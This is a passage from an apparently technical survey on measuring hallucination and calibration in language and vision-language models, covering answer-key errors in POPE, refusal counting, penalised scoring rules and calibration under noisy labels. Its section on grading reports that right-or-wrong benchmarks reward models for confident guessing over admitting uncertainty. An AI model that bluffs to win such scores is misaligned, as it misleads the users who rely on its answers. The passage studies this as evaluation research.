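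Paired questions expose a model's bias toward answering yes. The two questions in a pair have almost the same image and text, but one is labeled "yes" and the other "no", and the model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Always saying yes therefore scores 0%, and random guessing scores 25%. LLaVA-1.5 got 53% of individual Winoground questions right but only 7% of the pairs.

A bias towards yes can also make a method for reducing hallucinations look better than it is. Chan and colleagues made the late layers of LLaVA-1.5 draw less on the fixed opening text and more on the image and question. This raised accuracy on Winoground pairs from 7% to 20%, a real improvement. On POPE's random set, however, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 88.7%, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 49.7% to 42.0%. On a balanced test, these figures imply that the rate of false "yes" answers fell from 9.3%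 to 3.3%, while the rate of missed objects rose from 9.9% to 19.3%. Someone who counted only false "yes" answers would conclude that hallucinations had fallen by almost two-thirds.

### When the answer key is wrong

POPE's answer keys come from MSCOCO's annotations, so errors in those annotations can make the keys wrong. Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck all 500 images and agree on a label of "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question.

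| Original key | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", all sets | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| "No", random set | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular set | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial set | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Most wrong "yes" labels came from annotators marking one object as a similar or related one, such as a scooter as a motorcycle or parsley as broccoli. Wrong "no" labels came from objects that are hard to see, such as people behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear is a "bear".

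RePOPE corrects the wrong labels and drops the ambiguous questions. The table shows its effect on four models, with error counts averaged over the three sets.

| Model | F1 and rank, original keys | F1 and rank, corrected keys | False "yes", before and after | False "no", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) | 217 → 215 | 98 → 12 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) | 64 → 60 | 254 → 78 |
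| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) | 86 → 84 | 206 → 56 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) | 40 → 44 | 305 → 117 |

The large changes are in the last column. With POPE's original labels, the 78B model appeared to miss 254 objects, but about 70% of those misses involved a wrong or ambiguous label. Often the object was absent, and POPE counted the model's correct "no" as a miss. The 26B model answers "yes" more readily, so its answers tended to match the wrong "yes" labels and it lost fewer points to them.

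RePOPE is no longer balanced, with about 1,180 "yes" and 1,549 "no" questions per set, which also lowers the score of a model that answers "yes" too often. Calculating F1 for a balanced test from each model's error rates under the corrected labels gives 94.7% for the 78B model and 93.0% for the 26B model, so the corrected labels put the 78B model ahead even without the imbalance.

### Why label noise distorts rare errors most

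Wrong answer keys matter most when real errors are rare, as with the faulty references in SimpleQA. In POPE, 1.7% of the "no" keys are wrong because the object is in the image but was overlooked. If a model notices half of these objects, its correct answers to about 0.85% of the "no" questions count as hallucinations, however good it is at rejecting absent objects. These answers make up only 4% of its apparent hallucinations if it says yes to 20% of absent objects, but 46% if it says yes to 1%.

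Augustin and colleagues rechecked the images for 137 POPE questions that PaliGemma had answered "yes" where the key was "no". The object was there in 35 of them (25.5%), and another 31 were ambiguous. That leaves 71 clear hallucinations, about half the apparent number. Neuhaus and Hein report 138 false "yes" answers for PaliGemma-3B across POPE's 4,500 "no" questions, a rate of only 3.1%, so even a small share of wrong keys has a large effect on the measured rate.

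Wrong "yes" keys, by contrast, hide hallucinations. If annotators mistook a scooter for a motorcycle and the model does too, POPE marks the model's answer correct. Under the corrected keys, false "yes" answers on the random set rose from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B, from 22 to 45 for Ovis2-8B and from 12 to 33 for InternVL2.5-78B. Almost none of the "no" keys in this set were wrong, so nearly all of the extra cases had been marked correct because of wrong "yes" keys. Neuhaus and Hein therefore doubt that the random set can measure this kind of error reliably. The correction formulas for imperfect judges still require someone to look at the images again to estimate the key's error rates.

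Label errors matter less when the questions are harder. Augustin and colleagues built a benchmark called DASH-B from images in which two other models had reported an object that wasn't there, and had two people confirm that the object was absent. When the correct answer is no, PaliGemma2-3B gets 97.3% of POPE's questions right but only 40.9% of DASH-B's. With a hallucination rate near 60%, a few wrong labels barely change the result. But the researchers chose these images because models fail on them, so the rate is a poor guide to how often a model would fail on ordinary photographs.

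### Recognizing a false claim and producing one

Suppose a model describes a photo of a kitchen and mentions a sink, a stove and a vase, but there is no vase. The model also wrongly says yes when asked whether there is a dining table. The vase is the only hallucination in the description, and POPE would miss it unless one of its six yes/no questions was about a vase. Only the yes/no test catches the error about the table, because the description doesn't mention one.

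The two rates also have different denominators. A yes/no test divides by the number of absent objects that researchers asked about, while a test of descriptions might divide by the number of objects mentioned in the model's descriptions. A model can lower its error rate in descriptions by mentioning only obvious objects, but it can't do this on a yes/no test because researchers choose the objects.

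Fixing one type of hallucination may not fix the other. When Chan and colleagues shifted the weights in LLaVA-1.5, yes/no answers changed much more than other kinds of output. They also cite earlier evidence that the two types may have different causes, and criticize studies that combine them.

There is a mathematical link between recognizing and producing errors, though it doesn't involve asking questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start with a collection of texts, half of them valid and half plausible errors chosen at random. They treat the model as accepting a text if it assigns the text a probability above a fixed cutoff. They prove that, approximately,

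$$\text{error rate when generating} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate when classifying}$$

If a model misclassifies 10% of these texts, at least about 20% of what it generates will be wrong. The proof assumes that there are far more possible errors than valid texts and that the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated. Models are usually calibrated after the first stage of training, but later training often makes them less so. The theorem also uses the model's internal probabilities, not its yes/no answers, so it can't convert a POPE score into a hallucination rate for descriptions.

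### Where refusals go in the count

Models sometimes answer yes/no questions with neither yes nor no, and the error rate depends on how those replies are counted. Augustin and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini gave a valid reply for only 77.5% of the images on POPE. Of its valid replies about absent objects, 7.3% were a false "yes". If it gave valid replies equally often to all questions, its error rate for absent objects is 5.7% when invalid replies count as harmless and 28% when they count as errors.

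With open questions, benchmarks use different denominators, as the first section showed, and the choice can change which model looks best. Suppose three models each get 100 questions:

- Model A answers 60 correctly and 25 wrongly, and refuses 15.
- Model B answers 75 correctly and 20 wrongly, and refuses 5.
- Model C answers 30 correctly and 5 wrongly, and refuses 65.

| Hallucination rate | Model A | Model B | Model C | Where it is used |
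|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 25% | 20% | 5% | *HalluScore* |
| Wrong answers out of attempted questions | 29% | 21% | 14% | *HalluLens* |
| Wrong answers and refusals out of all questions | 40% | 25% | 70% | *Cross-Layer Attention Probing* |
| Wrong answers out of everything not correct | 62.5% | 80% | 7% | *AA-Omniscience* |

Model B has the best score in the third row and the worst in the fourth. It answers the most questions correctly, but when it doesn't produce the correct answer, it nearly always gives a wrong one instead of refusing. *AA-Omniscience* measures how often a model does this, and that rate can rise when a model becomes able to answer more questions correctly. The third row is one minus accuracy, so it penalizes model C's refusals as heavily as wrong answers.

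The *AA-Omniscience* hallucination rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions that a model didn't get right. The blog Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on this benchmark. The model therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions (86% of the remaining 43%), or 0.65 for every correct answer. The blog divides 86 by 57 and wrongly concludes that the model gives about 1.5 confident wrong answers for every correct one.

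Some studies use questions that have no answer, so that any attempt to answer counts as a hallucination. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters this way. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41%. With this approach, nobody has to check the answers, but if a question turns out to have an answer, a model that gets it right still counts as hallucinating.

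Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) compared a model judge with a rule that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence of a reply. For one reasoning model, the judge counted 20% of replies as refusals and the rule counted 1%. Many models had declined without saying so at the start. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the judge's labels matched human labels 97% of the time. The rule, which also graded correctness by string matching, matched them 84% of the time. A phrase rule can therefore miscount many refusals as hallucinations.

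### Why marking answers right or wrong rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks encourage models to hallucinate. Suppose a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, guessing earns 0.1 points on average. A guess never scores lower than "I don't know", however small its chance of being right.

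"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10 but might still give an honest "I don't know" less credit than a passable answer that contains a hallucination. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods, so the researchers expect guessing to persist even if a few specialized tests penalize it. Their argument shows that benchmarks give models an incentive to guess, but not how much of current models' guessing that incentive causes.

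Their proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to tell the model about the penalty. Each question comes with a confidence target $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being correct, answering is better than declining when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. The scores of models A, B and C show how much the target matters:

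| Confidence target | Penalty per wrong answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 35 | 55 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −15 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −165 | −105 | −15 |

At a target of 0.9, all three models would have scored better by refusing every question. But the scores in the table hold only if the models give the same answers at every target. Kalai and colleagues want to include the target in each question so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. Without a stated target, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one depends on the penalty.

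Penalties also magnify the effect of label errors. If a model answers 100 questions and gets 95 right, its score at a target of 0.9 is $95 - 5 \times 9 = 50$. If a judge wrongly rejects three of the correct answers, the score falls to $92 - 8 \times 9 = 20$. The judge's three errors lower measured accuracy by three percentage points but cut the score by 60%.

### Whether models follow a stated target

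Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models declined more questions as the target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, which means that fewer than 75% and 90% of their attempted answers, respectively, were right. They would have scored higher by declining every question.

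The team also tried a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. When the question stated no rule, the method reduced both errors and accuracy, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would have penalized it. When the question stated a rule, the method improved every model's score at every target. At a target of zero, where models aren't supposed to decline, the model chose the better of its two answers instead.

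Stating the scoring rule can also draw out correct answers that a model would otherwise withhold. OpenAI's o4-mini gets more than three-quarters of the original SimpleQA questions wrong but is still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. When the question states the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini becomes the more accurate of the two.

Smaller open models barely respond to the target. Moon tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on questions from the trivia sets TriviaQA and PopQA. With a target of 0.75, they declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share of questions they declined by less than one percentage point. Without it, raising the target lowered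 that share by 5.5 points.

Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a low target shouldn't answer it at a higher one. The 12 versions broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40%. In another test, Moon showed the models one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give that answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. So for most of them, lacking the probability that an answer is correct can't be the only reason for ignoring the target.

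Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on that test, but raising the target still had little effect on how often they declined real questions. Moon's review of other studies describes a similar pattern in stronger models, which declined more often as the target rose, but not at the right point. GPT-4o, for example, declined 47% of questions when the target was only 10%.

A low hallucination rate can therefore come from one line in the prompt. With the "I abstain" line and a target of 0.75, Moon's models answered 9% of questions, and 84% of those answers were right. Their hallucination rate was about 1.4% of all questions but 16% of the questions they attempted. The models also declined many questions they could answer correctly. At a target of 0.5, the released version of OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of 500 questions, but got 32% of them right when it had to answer.

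Its caution had little to do with the target, but the models had some usable information about which answers to keep. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, converted the reply into a calibrated probability and had a program use the target to decide whether to keep the answer. With a target of 0.5, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. When the models decided for themselves, they answered 7% and got 82% of those right. The method earned more points under the scoring rule because it answered more questions, despite its lower accuracy. However, when Moon calibrated the probabilities on TriviaQA and used them on PopQA with a target of 0.75, the method scored worse than declining every question.

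## Measuring calibration with imperfect labels

Calibration compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. Because accuracy is measured against labels, the measured-accuracy formula from the section on estimating rates applies within each confidence bin. Label errors change measured accuracy more in some bins than in others, which can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated or hide real miscalibration.

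### A perfectly calibrated model

Suppose a model gives equal numbers of answers with confidences of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and its accuracy at each level equals its confidence, so its true ECE is zero. The table shows its measured accuracy with labels from a string matcher that rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, and with labels from the judge in the earlier example, which has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8.

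| Confidence and true accuracy | Accuracy by matcher | Gap | Accuracy by judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | −3 points | 27% | +17 points |
| 30% | 21% | −9 points | 41% | +11 points |
| 50% | 35% | −15 points | 55% | +5 points |
| 70% | 49% | −21 points | 69% | −1 point |
| 90% | 63% | −27 points | 83% | −7 points |
| *ECE* | *0.15* | | *0.082* | |

With the matcher's labels, the model looks overconfident in every bin. The gap is largest in the high-confidence bins because more of their answers are correct, and the matcher rejects some correct answers.

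The judge also accepts some wrong answers, mostly in the low-confidence bins. The model therefore looks underconfident at low confidence and overconfident at high confidence. The switch occurs at 67%, where the judge's two kinds of error cancel out. A researcher could easily, but wrongly, conclude that the model's confidences are too extreme. Adding more questions would make this false pattern look more certain.

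Replacing ECE with another score doesn't solve the problem. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between confidence and label, where the label is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting the chance that its answer will be labeled correct, which equals its real chance of being right when the labels are true. With the matcher's labels, the calibrated model scores 0.218. If it multiplied all its confidences by 0.7, and so stated 63% for answers that are right 90% of the time, its score would improve to 0.188.

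### An overconfident model that looks calibrated

Suppose a model states confidences of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% equally often but is right only 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. Its true ECE is 0.25. A lenient judge accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. In the lowest bin, it accepts the 20% that are correct and half of the other 80%, for a total of 60%. The same calculation gives 70%, 80% and 90% in the other bins, so the measured ECE is zero.

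Real judges can be at least this lenient. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, Llama-3-8B accepted about three-quarters of Mistral-7B's hallucinated answers.

### Different labels for the same answers

The labels from that study show how far a calibration result can move when only the label source changes. Mistral-7B didn't state its confidence there, but suppose it had stated 80% for each of its 300 answers:

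| Label source | Answers accepted | Apparent calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 49.0% | overconfident by 31 points |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 41.3% | overconfident by 39 points |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 1.0% | overconfident by 79 points |
| Llama-3-8B, correctness prompt | 87.3% | underconfident by 7 points |

Changing only the prompt moves the gap by 40 points for GPT-5.4. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) likewise found that the same judge model can label the same answers differently under different prompts, while the randomness setting used to sample its labels mattered relatively little.

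The threshold has a similar effect for word-overlap labels. Santilli and colleagues varied the thresholds of several label sources and found that ROUGE-L's agreement with human labels depended heavily on the threshold. AlignScore, a model that scores whether one text supports another, had high agreement at all thresholds. Raising the ROUGE-L threshold can only turn accepted answers into rejected ones, so it lowers measured accuracy and makes any model look more confident than it should be.

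*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) compared two label sources on the same image predictions. The CLIP model estimated the probability that each picture showed an animal rather than a vehicle. Each picture had a reference label and three labels from different people. One adjustment changed CLIP's probabilities to match the average human vote in each bin. This lowered ECE from 2.8% to 0.45% when measured against the votes, but raised it when measured against the reference labels. Another adjustment, which allowed for the annotators' errors, raised ECE to 4.3% against the votes but lowered it against the reference labels, so a researcher with only the votes would have chosen the wrong adjustment.

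### What confidence refers to

In a multiple-choice test, the probability that a model assigns to option B is its confidence in B. Open answers have no fixed list of options. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), an early calibration study, left out free-form question sets because correct paraphrases made the answers hard to score. Later studies of open answers measure confidence in several ways:

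- **The probability of a string.** This combines the probabilities that the model assigned to each word or piece of a word in its answer.
- **The frequency of a meaning.** The researcher samples many answers, groups those that mean the same thing and uses the share in the largest group.
- **A stated number.** The model writes something like "Confidence: 80%".
- **A verdict on its own answer.** The model reads its answer and judges whether it is true, and the researcher uses the probability it assigns to the word "True".

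These measures of confidence can give very different results. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, using GPT-4o to judge correctness. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, the average ECE was 0.33 for the models' verdicts, 0.39 for string probability and 0.61 for stated numbers. On science questions, it was 0.08 for string probability and 0.15 for each of the other two. A claim that a model is overconfident therefore has to specify which measure of confidence the researchers used.

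A low ECE also doesn't mean that the confidence depends on the answer. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave every question a difficulty and set the confidence to the chance that a random answer to that question would be right. This confidence was the same for right and wrong answers to the same question, but its ECE was only 0.01. In their tests with real models, a score computed from the model's attention layers had the lowest ECE on PopQA, 0.05, but was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

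### Why confidence in a meaning needs a label for meaning

Suppose a researcher samples many answers from a model for each of 100 questions. For every question, 40% of the samples are a bare name, 30% are a short sentence with that name, 20% are a longer sentence with it, and 10% give a different name. The most common name is right for 90 of the 100 questions.

The model gives the main meaning 90% of the time and is right on 90% of questions, so its confidence in the meaning is perfectly calibrated. Two mismatches would hide this:

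- If the researcher uses the probability of the most likely string, confidence is only 40%. A judge that recognizes meaning finds the answer right 90% of the time, so the model looks underconfident by 50 points.
- If the researcher uses the frequency of the meaning but labels a sampled answer by exact match, only the bare name can pass. It makes up four-ninths of the samples with that meaning, so measured accuracy is 40% and the model looks overconfident by 50 points.

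Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, studied a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. The model often stated different confidences when it gave the same answer in different words. If confidence is supposed to depend only on the answer's meaning, at most one of those numbers can be right.

Even two measures of confidence in a meaning can disagree. Yu and colleagues calculate a score between 0 and 1 as $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the shares across all meanings. With the example's shares of 90% and 10%, the score is 0.72, not 0.90. If accuracy were 90%, the same samples would then suggest underconfidence.

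They also use labels to train the model, rewarding correct answers for agreeing with the model's other answers to the question and incorrect answers for disagreeing with them. For their Llama model, average ECE over four question sets fell from 0.17 to 0.11. However, if the label source marks a correct answer as incorrect, this training rewards the model for giving inconsistent answers where it should be consistent.

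### A framework based on sampled meanings

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, assign both the correctness label and the confidence to an answer's meaning. They sample 50 answers to each question and use GPT-5.4 to group them by meaning. They take the most common meaning as the model's answer and its frequency as the confidence, then compare the answer with the reference to judge whether it is correct.

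Choosing the most common meaning and measuring its frequency on the same samples inflates confidence. If a model gives two meanings equally often, the more common one in a sample of 50 makes up about 56% of the sample on average, because chance usually puts one of them ahead. The researchers avoid this by using half of the samples to choose the meaning and the other half to measure its frequency. They repeat this over ten random splits and average the results.

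The held-out method is biased in the opposite direction. If a less common meaning happens to be the most frequent in one half of the samples, its frequency in the other half will usually be lower than that of the model's most probable meaning. Wang, Xiao and colleagues prove that both estimates approach the same ECE as the number of samples grows.

For overconfident models, the held-out method gives the lower ECE of the two methods on close questions. With 50 samples, this lower estimate is more accurate, meaning closer to the limiting value, when the favorite leads by less than about 9 percentage points. When the lead is between about 9 and 20 points, the held-out ECE is still lower but farther from the limit. Above about 20 points, the two methods nearly agree.

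The table shows the results for SimpleQA, with the held-out method for confidence in a meaning.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, frequency of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Across these models and three question sets, the held-out frequency of meanings had a lower ECE than stated confidence in 12 of 15 cases. The researchers counted replies without a readable confidence as 100%, which would have raised the ECE of stated confidence wherever such replies were common. The comparison only shows which signal is better calibrated. If an application shows users the stated confidence, that confidence still needs its own test, even if the frequency has a low ECE.

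Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception because it consistently repeats wrong answers. Its most common answer to a SimpleQA question appeared in 83.5% of samples on average but was right only 48.2% of the time. Its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy than its consistency was.

The study doesn't measure the grader's error rates, but ordinary label error is unlikely to explain this gap. A grader that accepted no wrong answers would have to reject 42% of the correct ones to make a calibrated model look this overconfident. Label error could more easily explain the smaller gaps in the results. Grouping errors also matter because they change the confidence. Confidence falls if GPT-5.4 puts "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" in separate groups, and rises if it combines two different answers.

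### Correcting for a known error rate

If researchers know how often labels are wrong, they can correct each bin before calculating ECE. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, does this for models that sort medical images into $k$ classes. He assumes that a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, with every wrong class equally likely. Let $r = \epsilon/(k-1)$ be the chance that one particular wrong class has replaced the right one. In bin $i$, the measured accuracy $p_i$ is then related to the true accuracy $t_i$ by

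$$p_i = (1-\epsilon)\,t_i + r\,(1-t_i)$$

The model's correct predictions still match the label if the label is right, and its wrong predictions match if the label happens to be wrong in the same way. Solving for the true accuracy gives

$$\hat{t}_i = \frac{p_i - r}{1-\epsilon-r}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a sensitivity of $1-\epsilon$ and a false acceptance rate of $r$. With nine classes and 20% wrong labels, a bin with a true accuracy of 90% has a measured accuracy of 72%, which the formula corrects back to 90%. The correction requires only the average rate of wrong labels, so there is no need to identify which ones are wrong.

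For open questions, a faulty reference answer is the equivalent of a wrong class label. Because so many wrong answers are possible, a faulty reference will rarely match a model's error, and the second term nearly disappears. If 3% of references are faulty, as Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA, a model that is right 99% of the time when it states 99% confidence will appear right only 96% of the time.

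Penso tested the correction with temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate a model. It divides the model's raw scores by a number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A higher temperature makes the model less confident. Wrong labels make accuracy look too low in each bin, so the model appears overconfident and ordinary temperature scaling sets the temperature too high.

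Recalibrating one chest X-ray model with 20% wrong labels raised its ECE from 4.5% to 11.8% on clean test labels. With a correction for the wrong labels, recalibration lowered ECE to 1.3%, about the same as with clean labels.

Those results assume researchers know the error rate. When Penso estimated the pattern of label errors from the noisy data, the correction still helped in most tests but sometimes did harm. On the full chest X-ray dataset with 5% wrong labels, ECE was 12.9% with the estimated correction and 5.7% with ordinary temperature scaling. With 20% wrong labels, the estimated correction gave the lower ECE, 5.6% against 11.6%.

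The correction also assumes that, for a given true label, label errors don't depend on the model's confidence. A model judge may violate this assumption. GPT-5-mini tended to reject correct answers that were hedged, and a model may hedge most when it is unsure. Suppose the judge in the first example has a sensitivity of 0.7 instead of 0.9 for answers given with 50% confidence. It will accept 45% of those answers, and correcting with the average sensitivity of 0.9 turns this into 36%, which is farther from the true 50% than the raw figure. Estimating error rates separately for each bin, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

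### Using several unreliable annotators

Hanada and Futami also consider cases with no trusted labels at all, only several annotators who make mistakes. Let $a_j$ be the chance that annotator $j$ accepts a wrong answer and $b_j$ the chance that the annotator accepts a correct one. The method replaces each label $A_j$, which is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", with

$$U_j = \frac{A_j - a_j}{b_j - a_j}$$

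For a judge with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.9$, "correct" becomes 1.14 and "incorrect" becomes −0.29. Neither value makes sense as a label for a single answer, but their average over a bin gives the right accuracy. In the 90% bin of the first example, the judge accepts 83% of answers, so the average is $0.83 \times 1.14 - 0.17 \times 0.29$, or about 0.90. The method averages these values over annotators, giving more weight to the more reliable ones, and then calculates ECE as usual.

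Researchers rarely know $a_j$ and $b_j$, but they can estimate them from the pattern of agreement among annotators. Three annotators can produce eight combinations of labels, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. This matches the seven unknowns, which are two error rates for each annotator and the overall share of correct answers. Two annotators provide only three numbers for five unknowns. Hanada and Futami solve this by splitting the answers into a high-confidence and a low-confidence group, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. This works as long as the groups differ in true accuracy.

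The calculation assumes that each annotator's error rates are the same at every confidence level and that annotators make their errors independently. Researchers must also know whether an annotator's acceptance is evidence for or against an answer being correct, and they usually assume that annotators accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. Model judges often violate the independence assumption, as noted earlier, and the method would then treat their shared mistakes as the truth.

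The method worked well in simulations that met its assumptions. With three annotators and 8,000 examples, its ECE estimates were off by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points on average. A simple majority vote came close in one of the other test conditions, because two of three fairly accurate annotators rarely make the same mistake when their errors are independent.

The researchers then recalibrated ordinary classifiers on real data with simulated annotators. On income data, recalibrating with the average vote in each bin raised ECE from 6.6% to 9.2%, while using the corrected labels lowered it to 0.8%. On a medical dataset, however, temperature scaling with corrected labels raised ECE from 10.7% to 12.1%.

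### Discounting suspicious labels

*LWCAL* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recalibrates a model without needing a known label error rate or several annotators. The method gives less weight to labels that contradict confident predictions, then fits a curve from the model's confidence to the weighted labels. It was tested on nine small yes/no prediction tasks with clean test labels. With 10% of the other labels wrong, it reduced ECE from 0.158 to 0.053, while the same kind of curve fitted without weights reduced it to 0.085. With 40% wrong, LWCAL raised ECE from 0.185 to 0.198.

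The method relies on the model usually being right when it confidently disagrees with a label. This assumption is risky in hallucination research. When a language model confidently gives a false answer and the label correctly marks it wrong, the method treats the label as suspect and would therefore discount some of the best evidence that the model is overconfident.

### Noisy labels that change the model

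In the examples so far, bad labels distort a measurement or lead to a bad adjustment afterwards. They can also affect training. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small model called Laya, which reads a message and chooses among named options, such as the departments that could handle a customer's request. They replaced some of its training labels with wrong ones but left the test labels unchanged. In the table, "similar option" means the replacement was the option the model was most likely to confuse with the original label.

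| Wrong training labels | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% | 7.0% | +6.6 points |
| 10%, random option | 86.7% | 6.4% | −4.6 points |
| 20%, random option | 83.5% | 13.1% | −12.3 points |
| 40%, random option | 78.1% | 24.4% | −24.3 points |
| 20%, similar option | 79.4% | 8.9% | −7.2 points |

With 10% wrong labels, accuracy and ECE were nearly the same as before, but average confidence fell from about 93% to 82%, so an overconfident model became underconfident. ECE did not show this change because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. The direction also reversed with 20% of labels changed to a similar option, and ECE again stayed fairly close to its original value. Reporting average confidence minus accuracy alongside ECE would show the reversal.

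Training on contradictory labels could have lowered Laya's confidence, because it teaches a model to spread its probability over more options. The training program also set the temperature on part of the same noisy data, and Penso's results suggest that this alone would make the model less confident. Khan and Misri didn't separate the two effects, and they trained only once in each noisy setting. A language model wrote all the original labels, including those used for testing, and another model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels.

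### When people disagree

The corrections above assume that every answer has one true label and that annotators who disagree with it are wrong. These assumptions don't fit questions on which informed people can reasonably differ, such as whether "around 1890" is an acceptable answer when the exact year is 1889.

Suppose 60% of annotators accept each of 100 such answers, and a model gives each a 60% chance of being acceptable. A majority vote labels all 100 answers correct, so the model looks underconfident by 40 points. It would appear calibrated only if it stated 100% confidence in answers that 40% of annotators reject. If researchers instead use the share of votes as the label, the gap is zero. The main argument for comparing confidence with the distribution of votes is that the majority label discards uncertainty that the model estimated correctly.

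The usual expected calibration error (ECE) can hide errors on individual answers because it averages across them, even when the labels are vote shares. If a model states 60% confidence in each of two answers, and 20% of people accept one while everyone accepts the other, the average vote share is 60% and ECE is zero. But the model is off by 40 points on each answer. Comparing confidence with the vote share for each answer would reveal these errors.

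Comparing a model's stated confidence with the share of labelers who judge an answer correct requires many votes per answer. If five people label each answer and the true share is 60%, a model that states exactly 60% will still differ from the observed share by about 17 points on average. A study would have to subtract this expected difference or collect more votes before attributing the difference to miscalibration.

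The objection to using vote shares is that many disagreements are mistakes. If 40% of annotators think Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model shouldn't assign a 40% probability to that claim. Scoring the model against the votes would reward it for repeating a common misconception. Hanada and Futami therefore aim for calibration to a single true label and distinguish their work from methods that model the distribution of annotators' judgments. In their image experiment, matching the votes more closely moved the model farther from the reference labels.

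The right target is the share of votes when predicting how many people would accept an answer, and the single label when estimating whether a factual claim is true. Most datasets contain disagreement from both ambiguity and factual error, and the votes alone can't separate the two, since a 60–40 split could come from a vague question or from 40% of annotators being misinformed. Researchers therefore have to settle the factual disagreements first and keep the vote shares only for the cases that remain open.

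## Comparing hallucination detectors under different labels

Researchers usually compare hallucination detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random wrong answer above a random correct one. If label errors are unrelated to the detectors' scores, every useful detector looks worse than it is, but the best one should still rank first. But if something such as answer length influences both the labels and the scores, a useless detector can rank above a good one.

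### Random errors pull AUROC toward chance

Let $A$ be a detector's true AUROC. Let $a$ be the share of wrong answers among those labeled correct, and $b$ the share of correct answers among those labeled wrong. The measured AUROC compares pairs made up of one answer labeled correct and one labeled wrong. Each pair is one of four kinds:

| The answer labeled correct is really | The answer labeled wrong is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the answer labeled wrong scores higher |
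|---|---|---|---|
| correct | wrong | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $A$ |
| correct | correct | $(1-a)\,b$ | 0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | $a\,(1-b)$ | 0.5 |
| wrong | correct | $ab$ | $1-A$ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUROC}} = 0.5 + (A-0.5)(1-a-b)$$

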